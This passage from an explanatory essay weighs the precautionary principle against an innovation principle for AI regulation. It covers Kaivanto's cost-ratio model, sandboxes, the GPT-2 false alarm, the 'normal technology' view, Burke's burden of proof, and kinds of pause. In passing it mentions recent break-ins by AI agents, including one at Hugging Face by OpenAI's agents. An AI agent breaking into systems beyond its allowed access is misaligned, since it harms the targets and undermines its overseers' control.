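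Kaivanto uses "weak precaution" to mean stopping a technology without waiting for better evidence. If the ratio is very high, the regulator should permit the technology without waiting, which he calls the weak innovation principle. At intermediate ratios, the regulator should wait and monitor. The same formula gives all three answers, so a regulator can follow both principles without contradicting itself. European industry groups have promoted an innovation principle since 2013, and its weak form requires only that regulators count the benefits lost when they wrongly stop a technology.

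The strong versions do conflict. Their supporters treat one of the two errors as infinitely bad, so no formula can trade it off against the finite harm of the other.

The model also helps to explain why people reach such different conclusions. If they don't trust the tests at all, the decision depends only on the ratio of the two costs and the share of models they think are dangerous. If stopping a safe model costs 1 and permitting a dangerous one costs 1,000, someone who thinks that 0.2 per cent of models are dangerous should stop them all, and someone who thinks that 0.05 per cent are dangerous should permit them all. Kaivanto admits that rival interest groups will contest the numbers.

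Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes as a good way to find out more. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, which limits the harm from mistakes while the regulator learns. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Kaivanto thinks they suit particular applications, such as a program that helps doctors read scans, but probably not general-purpose models. The regulator needs to work out what could go wrong and how much harm it would do, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, including malicious ones. People can also run some of these models on their own computers, in any country.

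This is a good reason for doubt, but it also counts against Kaivanto's method. If nobody can estimate the loss from wrongly permitting a general-purpose model, nobody can put the right number into his formula when deciding whether to pause one. The formula still shows that better tests are valuable, because they lower the combined expected loss from the two errors, however large each loss is. In the example above, the better test lets through a few more dangerous models than stopping everything would, but permitting most of the harmless ones avoids a much larger loss.

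### False alarms and normal technology

Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, favour an innovation principle that Kaivanto considers a mirror image of the strongest precaution. They argue that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage AI and find targeted solutions to specific problems "if they occur". They warn that otherwise fewer people will adopt AI and economic growth will suffer.

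Waiting for problems works reasonably well when people can repair the damage, as with a program that wrongly rejects job applicants. It doesn't work for a disaster that leaves no one alive to pass laws. Most innovations are harmless, but that isn't much of a reason to wait for problems either. If 99 models in 100 are safe and the other one causes a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from releasing a model is 10 units, ten times the harm from a delay.

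Others point to past warnings that did not come true. In a column for Blaze Media (2026), James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company, where Amodei was then research director, feared fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and Czerniawski notes that it "didn't destroy civilization". He accepts that AI poses real risks, but wants evidence before governments slow a whole industry. He wants companies to fix the specific faults behind the recent break-ins, such as test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

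One false alarm is weak evidence against precaution. With the figures in the example, it would be worth delaying every model that had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even though 99 of every 100 such alarms would be false. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 also had nothing to do with the end of civilisation, and people did later use better models to produce propaganda. But false alarms also make people stop listening, which the example leaves out. Bostrom makes the same point about pausing too early, and it is a good reason to save drastic measures for when the evidence is better.

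Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the models improve quickly. Failures also make people cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. As a broader alternative to precaution, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand accidents and misuse. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, for example by increasing inequality.

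If they are right about the timetable, a pause is less necessary, but it also does less harm. When benefits take decades to spread, holding back one model for six months would lead to far fewer than 31 million deaths. Their argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting the technology, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Burke and the burden of proof

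Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, wants the people building AI to bear the burden of proof. In a December 2026 essay, he recalls a senior government adviser who thought the conservative approach was to let AI spread and legislate once problems appeared. Littlejohn thinks this treats society like software, in which someone can always patch a bug.

He appeals to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. Burke thought the innovator had to make the case for change, because it is much easier to break an institution than to restore it. Two centuries earlier, the theologian Richard Hooker had told church reformers to "accept that the burden of proof is on you".

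AI could change work and human relationships in ways that nobody can undo, and that possibility is enough to support the Wingspread statement's rule on the burden of proof, whatever the probability of extinction. But Littlejohn doesn't think conservatives can simply shout "Stop", because the AI race would overwhelm them. He wants change to be slow enough for laws and customs to keep up, and he welcomes Silicon Valley's talk of pacing.

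Sunstein would probably suspect loss aversion here, along with an overly favorable view of a status quo in which 170,000 people die every day. Littlejohn can answer that radical upheavals have a bad record, and that people at least know the harms they already live with. But Littlejohn's principle also applies to some of the proposed remedies. A worldwide system for monitoring chips would be new and hard to dismantle, so by Burke's reasoning its supporters also bear a burden of proof.

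### How far the objections reach

| Objection | Against strong precaution | Against weak precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Every option carries risk | Defeats any version that ignores the risks of restriction | None |
| Delay loses benefits | Serious, unless the harm threshold is very high | Can rule out a measure that isn't cost-effective |
| Delay adds danger, through rivals, jumps or concentrated power | Serious | Equally serious |
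| Most innovations are harmless | Some force | None, since weak precaution covers only serious threats |
| GPT-2 was a false alarm | Some force | A reason to ask for better evidence |
| AI is a normal technology | Serious, if true | Little, since building resilience is itself a precaution |

Sunstein accepts weak precaution and would call for research when the evidence of harm is weak, disclosure when it is somewhat stronger and controls when it is stronger still. Lost benefits don't refute a weak principle such as the one in the Rio Declaration, because it covers only cost-effective measures.

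A delay that makes a catastrophe more likely isn't a precaution under any version of the precautionary principle. Supporters of a pause can't dismiss this danger just because it is speculative, since they ask others to take speculative dangers seriously.

The risks of delay depend on the remedy. Compulsory testing and protection against theft slow developers only a little, so they give rivals little chance to gain ground and leave little postponed progress to make up later. Among pauses, Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy retains roughly this kind of pause, which can't last long because leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to exempt military projects and to outlast its purpose. A worldwide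 prohibition could avoid some of those exemptions, but Bostrom thinks it is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere.
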